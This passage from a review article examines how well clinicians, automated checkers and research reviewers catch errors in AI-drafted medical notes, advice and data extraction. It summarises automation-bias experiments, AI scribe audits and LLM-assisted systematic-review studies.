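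A source may also support a claim but be unsuitable for the decision at hand. *When fluency outpaces provenance* recommends considering the study's design, date and population as well. For example, a trial in adults under 50 could support a general statement about a blood-pressure drug but be of little help in treating the 74-year-old man.

### Errors in the source, and sources behind a paywall

VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, but records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied forward from earlier notes. When a doctor writes a new note to correct a mistake, the old note remains, and the search can still retrieve it. The judge receives the date of every note, but Chung and colleagues' results suggested that it made little use of the dates.

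Searching only recent notes would avoid some of these errors but lose useful evidence. With other settings unchanged, VeriFact's agreement on single claims was 88.8% when it searched the whole record and 83.6% when it searched only the current hospital stay. Checking a dose against the current medication chart is safer than any search, because an old note listing 5 mg of bisoprolol could appear to support the wrong dose in the draft.

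AI errors in the record are a greater threat to this kind of check because they remove its main advantage. Suppose an AI scribe wrongly put "bisoprolol 5 mg" in a clinic note and a doctor signed it without noticing. A source check of the discharge summary would find that note and might confirm the error. VeriFact's test couldn't reveal this problem because its patient notes date from 2001 to 2012, before anyone used LLMs to write them.

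Audits have found many fabricated references in published papers. A checker who searches the open web for a nonexistent paper may therefore find its title in another article's reference list and take that as evidence that the paper exists. The checker should instead look for the paper's own record in a database or on the publisher's site.

Sometimes the work exists but the checker can't read it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that users may lack the database access, time or specialist knowledge to check a source. An automated tool without a subscription may have only the abstract. If the blood-pressure trial had counted strokes as a secondary outcome, the abstract might not mention them, so the tool could wrongly reject the claim. The accurate verdict is "source unavailable", and a researcher who needs the claim will have to get the full paper from a library or its authors.

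### Facts missing from the draft

Like any check that starts from the draft, VeriFact can't detect omissions. It already splits the record into facts, so a developer could reverse the check and look for each fact in the summary. But the typical patient in the study had 25 notes averaging 375 words each, or roughly 9,000 words, and the typical AI summary had 164 words. The summary leaves out nearly everything in the record, and most of those omissions are appropriate. A reverse check would report thousands of words of omissions without showing which ones could hurt the patient.

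A hospital could make the task manageable by having clinicians decide in advance what every summary must include, such as allergies, medication changes and pending test results. The checker would then search the record for those items and confirm that each one appears in the draft. This could catch the missing penicillin allergy if the search finds the nurse's entry. In a literature review, the equivalent omission is a relevant study that the AI never cited. The researcher has to search the databases again to find it, because checking the existing references won't reveal it.

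## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Errors that the other checks miss reach the clinician who signs. To measure how many errors clinicians catch, researchers usually plant mistakes in AI advice and count how many the clinicians miss. Planting the mistakes lets researchers know where they are and include enough of them to count. But most of the experiments concern diagnosis, where the AI gives one answer per case, so they are only indirect evidence of how well clinicians would find one wrong sentence in a long draft.

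### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

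| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The figure for this group is imprecise because it had only five members.

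The last column may understate how many errors the radiologists noticed, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong category still counted as incorrect. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and experience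 gave only partial protection in the mammogram experiment, so these results don't establish that experience protects readers fully.

AI can also mislead a reader by leaving something out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen cases with many AI errors. Still, it is the closest experimental parallel to the missing penicillin allergy.

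### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested drafted text. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area and asked them to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Four drafts had a serious error:

- a typo in the name of a medication;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
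- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and each error got past at least 13 of the 20. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others must have edited it but left the error in. Edits therefore don't necessarily mean that a physician has checked the draft.

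The errors required different kinds of checking. A physician had to know the current guidance or look it up to notice that the vaccination advice was outdated. The error in the child's case could be caught by reading the symptoms in the parent's message and thinking about the diagnosis. Only five of the 20 physicians caught it, and better access to sources would not have helped the other 15.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. These ratings are understandable for the full set, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But doctors can't report errors they haven't noticed, so a hospital that asks them whether an AI tool is safe will learn little about the errors they miss.

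Because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies.

### Wrong advice from ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would resist bad advice from an LLM. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and later appeared in *NEJM AI*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each, as well as their usual resources.

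Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. Physicians given unchanged AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

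That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Both groups had AI advice, but only one group's advice contained planted errors. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians in that group did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the 14-point difference may come from their getting less useful advice, rather than from wrong advice harming their performance.

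Another trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include a group without AI. Physicians who could use an LLM scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. That lower score doesn't show that the half-wrong advice in Qazi's trial, where physicians scored 73.3%, was better than none, because unaided scores vary widely between trials. In one that Sánchez describes, physicians had a median score of 74% without an LLM and 76% with access to GPT-4.

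The trial also can't show whether training reduced the effect, because every participant had taken the course, though training clearly didn't prevent it. Qazi's group has since tested a behavioural nudge against the same problem in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would lower scores. A misleading textbook or a confident but mistaken colleague might have lowered them just as much, and the trial had no group that received wrong advice from a person. If so, the result is mostly evidence about the effect of wrong advice in general, rather than of AI in particular.

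In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference to accuracy. The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but they relied on it just as much.

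People differed a great deal in how they responded:

| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Right diagnosis once | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Based on these figures, radiologists given wrong advice still reached the right diagnosis about 50% of the time, and the other physicians about 38%. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled.

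Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore probably right about why doctors accept errors. This does little to reassure a hospital that depends on review, because an accepted error can harm the patient whatever the reason. AI also changes how often and when doctors receive advice. As Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas an AI system can present its answer first, every time.

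### An AI system that gets worse

A system can also work well for months and then fail, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its answers by hand to be right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10.

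The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected the AI's answer. They therefore caught 58% of its errors in that block, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, which didn't improve their final results but did show how well they performed unaided. Their unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly over the four blocks, which suggests that the recordings hadn't become harder. But their confidence in their unaided answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the system.

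After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. The figure rose to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants had an extra clue in the last block, where the visual display came from a different recording than the sound.

Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants saw no patient and had no vital signs to consult. The decline was quicker and steeper than most real faults would be. A subtler fault would do less damage per case but would probably take longer to notice.

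Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone outside the company had tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to estimate the error rate. A hospital can estimate it much better by comparing thousands of predictions with patient outcomes.

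### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success. Under the first, a person working with AI should do better than the AI alone. Under the second, the person should do no worse than they would without AI.

In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but scored lower than they had without it. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, likewise concludes that clinicians can perform worse with an AI system than without one if they trust it and it is wrong often enough.

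The first standard is demanding when the AI is good and almost meaningless when it is bad, since one correct answer is enough to beat a system that is always wrong. As with the invented draft of 200 claims, the reviewer has to repair more answers than they spoil. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer spoils a share *s* of its correct answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, the condition is:

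*(1 − a) × c > a × s*

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The participants' decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 48% for the AI. But if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, participants with the same acceptance and rejection rates would do better by accepting everything. Those rates would probably change, because people who see fewer errors tend to reject less.

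AI can greatly improve clinicians' diagnoses. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases, so bad AI advice can explain at most 13 of them. When clinicians overruled the AI after a disagreement, their final diagnosis was right 31.7% of the time.

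A discharge summary that a doctor has reviewed can be judged against a draft that nobody read or against a summary the doctor wrote herself. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, review removed about a third of the planted errors, so it improved on unread drafts as long as the physicians' edits didn't introduce as many new errors. The experiment couldn't test the second comparison because it had no group that wrote its own replies.

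### Planted errors and real ones

The experiments differ in so many ways that their catch rates aren't strictly comparable, but they fall within a fairly narrow range:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | How often participants were right despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%) | About 33% |
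| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | About 50% of radiologists' diagnoses, 38% of other physicians' |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 20 of 40 (50%) | 58% in the last block |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 (52%) | 50% |

Deployed systems are usually wrong less often than this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that used an AI system's own errors. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Only 12 readings, or one for every ten wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. This is far better than the results in the table, though the definition presumably excludes cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake unaided.

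Drafted text is harder to place on this scale because its error rate depends on whether you count notes or sentences. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in nearly a third of AI-drafted notes, which is as high as the rate of wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. But most sentences in a faulty note are fine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, of which 1.47% were hallucinations. At that rate, a doctor would read about 68 sentences for each hallucination she could catch, whereas participants in the experiments in the table met an error every two to five items.

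*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 evaluation of 100 clinical summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 25 had omissions and 2 had hallucinations.

Errors are probably harder to catch when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their experiment, the many sound drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. But when errors are rare, doctors also send fewer faulty drafts. At the experiment's error and catch rates, a doctor who reviewed 100 drafts would receive about 22 faulty ones and send about 15 of them. If only 2 of the 100 were faulty and she caught them at half the rate, she would send one or two.

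Planted errors may also be more or less obvious than real ones. If an experimenter changes a BI-RADS category, the change can be detected only from the image. A real AI error may be absurd, or it may be the mistake that most doctors would make with the same information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) could measure this because its AI assistant made its own errors. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

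When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion accounts for at most about 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and that difference could be due to chance. Overall, the doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the assistant.

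The 38.8% measures correlated errors between a person and an AI system. Doctors are less likely to catch a mistake they would have made themselves, and an experiment with planted errors may contain few such mistakes. The problem should be smaller for transcription errors, because a doctor who checks the bisoprolol dose against the medication chart has no particular reason to repeat the AI's misreading.

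Sensing that something is wrong isn't always enough to catch an error. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The physicians in the X-ray experiment were also less confident when their diagnosis was wrong.

None of these experiments put a patient at risk, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. People may read less carefully when nobody can be harmed, or more carefully because they know researchers are watching. The working conditions, however, were favorable. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and Schlicker's sat in a quiet room with good headphones and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Doctors with less time and more interruptions would probably catch fewer errors.

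The experiments also used either an old AI system or none. Qazi's trial and the simulated consultations both used GPT-4o, while Dratsch and Gaube used no system. The system's age matters less than it would in a test of the AI, because the experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, and that need not change with each new model. But newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are likely to be in harder cases, where the doctor is also least sure of the answer.

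## What clinicians correct in AI-drafted notes and messages

When clinicians use AI drafts with real patients, researchers have no planted errors or known list of errors to check against, so they either ask the clinicians what was wrong with a draft or compare it with the version the clinicians signed or sent. Both methods reveal only the errors that clinicians notice, so researchers can't count how many were missed.

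### Errors that physicians reported

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, biased wording and "accidental inclusions", things said in the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians scored each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

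| Problem | Drafts affected | Drafts in which it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

About a third of the drafts (32%) had a problem that scored at least 1, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had one that scored 4 or 5. One of the 19 included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

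The physicians responsible for the notes counted these errors themselves. They had been in the room, so they could recognise an invented symptom that an outsider might accept. But they had no recording to check against, and they typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit. More importantly, a physician who overlooks an error when rating a draft will probably overlook it when signing the note too. The survey therefore tends to miss the same errors that end up in the patient's record.

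Omissions made up 45% of the problems reported in the study by Taylor and colleagues, but 83.8% of the errors Draper and colleagues found by checking scribe notes against transcripts. Part of the gap arises because Taylor and colleagues counted a draft with five omissions only once. Physicians working from memory may also overlook missing facts, which would contribute to the gap.

The physicians had volunteered as early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts they were asked to rate. Severity scores also depended on one person's judgement. A false statement that a patient was on methadone scored 3, while a false instruction to continue the current dose of the diabetes drug metformin scored 5.

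### Edits to scribe drafts

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the signed notes instead of relying on what physicians report. Their paper, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, covers 200 notes from 73 clinicians and 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine, drafted by two commercial AI scribes. A program found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edited passages and labelled by subject. A passage could have several labels.

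| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names, pronouns and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Switching between lay and medical terms | 7.2% |

Many of the edits look like corrections. One clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg, and another changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Clinicians also corrected misspelled names, which scribes often get wrong because most can't look them up in the patient's chart. Some edits made a diagnosis less certain, as when "due to" became "likely due to". Others turned long paragraphs into bullet points or numbered plans, or moved facts to a different section.

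The labels record what a passage was about, not whether the draft was wrong. An edit that adds the location of a scan counts the same as one that replaces a scan the patient never had. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts or the signed notes were correct. One clinician replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc". The researchers treated this as a change from lay to medical language, but the two phrases describe different findings, so the edit may have corrected an error or introduced one.

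Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked 30 clinicians at the same health system why they edit AI drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned making notes professional and quick to review (26), adding detail their specialty needs (25), or meeting billing and legal requirements (25). These are numbers of clinicians, so they don't show how often each reason leads to an edit.

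Some of the accuracy problems were serious. One scribe had recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's, and another draft included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to talk about it. Other edits do not necessarily mean that the scribe misheard anything. A neurosurgeon described adding the number of weeks of physical therapy a patient had completed, because insurers require it before they approve an operation. Another clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection.

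### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues measured how many planted errors physicians left in drafted replies to simulated messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues studied real messages and measured how much of each draft physicians kept. They followed 100 physicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. For each message, the physician saw a GPT-4 draft and chose to start from it or from a blank reply. The system didn't let them send a draft straight away.

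Physicians started from the AI draft in 529 of 919 replies (58%), but in 302 of these, the sent reply had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Some physicians may have chosen the draft by accident and then deleted it. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, clearly built on the AI's text. Among specialties with more than a few messages, draft use ranged from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics.

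The researchers concluded that the results implied safe use, but they measured only how many words the draft and the final message shared. If a physician changes only "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" in a 54-word reply, 98% of the words stay the same, even though the edit may have prevented an overdose. A physician who rewrites a correct draft in a warmer tone could keep almost none of its words.

The study's example is just as hard to interpret. A patient who had had norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The AI draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The physician's reply recommended four weeks, explained what further tests might follow and wished the patient well. The physician may have added the extra week to correct the draft, as a precaution for that test or out of personal habit.

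### Missing facts and missing reasons

A false statement at least appears in the note, where a reader can question it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic whose Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A physician can see that something is wrong in both cases without a recording.

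*For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), points out that clinicians editing a draft have to know what should be in the note to notice that something is missing. Several clinicians in the Irvine interviews said they add negative findings that the scribe left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied. If the clinician forgets to add "no chest pain", the note still reads well, but the next doctor can't tell whether anyone asked.

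Omissions are common even in summaries by more recent models. In the 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians reported omissions in 25 of 100 summaries and hallucinations in only 2, but they also reported inaccuracies in 20. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital physicians at Stanford used the tool for 10 weeks. Like the physicians at Davis, they were judging drafts for their own work. They gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and the unused ones may have been worse.

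Physicians gave similar feedback on a tool that summarises patients' charts. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians provided 147 sets of comments, which mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

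Independent reviewers have also found far more omissions than hallucinations in AI drafts. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians assessed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had written them. Two reviewers assessed each summary. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, the AI summaries averaged 1.75 omissions and 0.23 hallucinations, compared with 0.86 and 0.31 for the physician-written summaries.

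An AI summary can also list every treatment but leave out the reasons for it. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions, including one started by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's new medicines but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician couldn't tell whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from one anonymous poster and the replies.

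Still, the case suggests why the signing doctor may not notice this kind of omission. A doctor who chose the anticonvulsant already knows the reason, so the summary may seem complete to her. The gap becomes obvious to the next clinician, who has to decide whether to continue the drug. Checking the summary against the record won't reveal the omission if the reason was never written down.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

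O'Kane and colleagues write that human review makes a meaningful difference to AI-generated notes, citing a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They studied 217 notes that physicians at two US health organisations dictated in 2016, years before LLM-based AI scribes.

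The software only converted the physicians' dictation into text, without summarising a conversation or selecting what to include. Its errors were mostly misheard, missing or extra words, such as "grown mass" for "groin mass". Professional transcriptionists then corrected the text, and the physicians reviewed and signed it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
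|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The total fell by 447 errors, 427 of them (96%) at the transcriptionist stage. The physicians' own review then roughly halved the number that remained, from 41 to 21. O'Kane and colleagues say that the notes came from speech recognition but don't mention the transcriptionists. An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the physician, so the result of the physicians' review is more relevant. It is still a weak guide, because the physicians were checking their own sentences after the transcriptionists had removed most of the errors.

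Some physicians apparently signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank and question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

### What edit logs leave out

Hospitals can get editing figures from scribe vendors without extra work for physicians. At Davis, the vendor supplied these figures for 960 notes. Physicians typically changed 9.0% of the words, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

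Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean a draft was poor. Ear, nose and throat surgeons gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they typically changed 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. Family physicians reported problems in some of their drafts but typically changed only 8.3% of the words. The rated notes may not be the same as the measured notes, but the pattern fits what clinicians said about style and specialty detail.

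An unedited note also doesn't show whether the physician checked the draft. If the 143 unedited notes were as error-prone as the drafts that physicians rated, about 8 entered the record with an error that scored 4 or 5. If physicians read every draft and left only the good ones unedited, the number could be zero. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes to detect changes in vigilance, but that share would rise if physicians read less carefully or if the drafts improved.

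To find out which errors physicians correct, leave in or add, a hospital would need to compare both the draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit and the patient's record. It should choose the notes at random and include those signed without edits. Before seeing either version, a reviewer would list the facts the note ought to contain, so that the audit could count omissions. Two reviewers would then look for errors in both versions without knowing which was which.

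Zhou and colleagues' method is a useful model. They replayed each dictation at different speeds to make an accurate transcript, and used patients' records to resolve unclear passages. Two people independently marked errors in a subset of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, so one reviewer isn't enough. For scribe notes, someone would also have to ask physicians about facts they had added from an examination or from memory, because the recording might not contain them.

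The audit could also show whether physicians leave drafts unedited because the drafts are correct. If so, the unedited drafts should have far fewer errors than the edited drafts had before editing. Similar error rates would suggest that many physicians are editing for style or signing without checking.

The audit would have to be large because serious errors are rare. At the rate reported at Davis, 400 drafts would include about 21 with a serious error. If physicians corrected half of those, the true rate at which they catch serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 71%. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 1,800 drafts. The hospital would also have to plan ahead, because scribe products differ in how long they keep recordings, and O'Kane and colleagues note that guidance recommends automatic deletion where appropriate.

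## Whether researchers and peer reviewers catch AI errors

The most favourable evidence on checking AI output in research comes from data extraction, in which reviewers copy results from published studies into a table. The studies remain available, so researchers can compare them with the checked table to see whether it was right. The evidence on reference lists is much less favourable. Authors, peer reviewers and editors have missed many fabricated references, though nobody knows what share of all fabricated references they missed.

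### Extraction by AI, verification by a person

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two workflows in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, a person extracted the data and a second person verified them. In the other, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. Both teams worked on the same 63 studies, which had 9,341 data items. Adjudicators who didn't know which team had produced which table compared the tables and checked the original studies where the tables differed.

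Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk about the study, breaks down the errors that remained after verification:

| Error | Human-only workflow | AI-assisted workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 11.0% of items | 9.0% of items |
| Major error, which could lead to a wrong conclusion | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Missed data | 6.5% | 5.5% |
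| Data in the wrong place | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Fabricated data | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The AI-assisted workflow was slightly more accurate overall than the human-only one and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but it did worse on fabricated data. An estimated 75 fabricated items remained in the AI-assisted tables after verification, compared with an estimated 47 in the human-only tables.

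The study compares whole workflows, and it is good evidence that a review team can replace the first extractor with Claude if a person still verifies the result. But these figures count only the errors that remained after verification, so we can't tell from them how many of Claude's errors the verifier caught. The verifier would have removed a quarter of the errors if 12% of Claude's items were wrong to begin with, and half if 18% were wrong.

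In an earlier test without a verifier, Claude made 6 errors in 160 items from ten drug trials, or 3.8% (Gartlehner 2024, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a previous version of the talk). That is less than half the error rate that remained after verification in the six reviews. The result doesn't settle the matter because the ten trials were an easier test. They were well written and reported nearly everything the researchers asked for.

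Studies of human data extraction offer only rough evidence, because the verifiers were checking people's mistakes rather than AI's. Gartlehner's 2025 talk lists error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracts data alone and 16% to 24% when a second person verifies the work. If the studies behind those ranges were otherwise similar, verification removed about 30% to 55% of the errors, which is close to the share of wrong AI advice that clinicians resisted in most of the experiments.

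Both workflows may also have left more errors than the table shows. The two teams gave different answers on 22.8% of the items, and the adjudicators concentrated on those. If both teams copied the same wrong number, it would probably have counted as correct.

The Claude models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. For some of those trials, the team also intends to compare Claude's unchecked output with the correct answers. It could then calculate the share of Claude's errors that the human verifier caught, though the plan doesn't list that as an outcome.

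### AI as the second extractor

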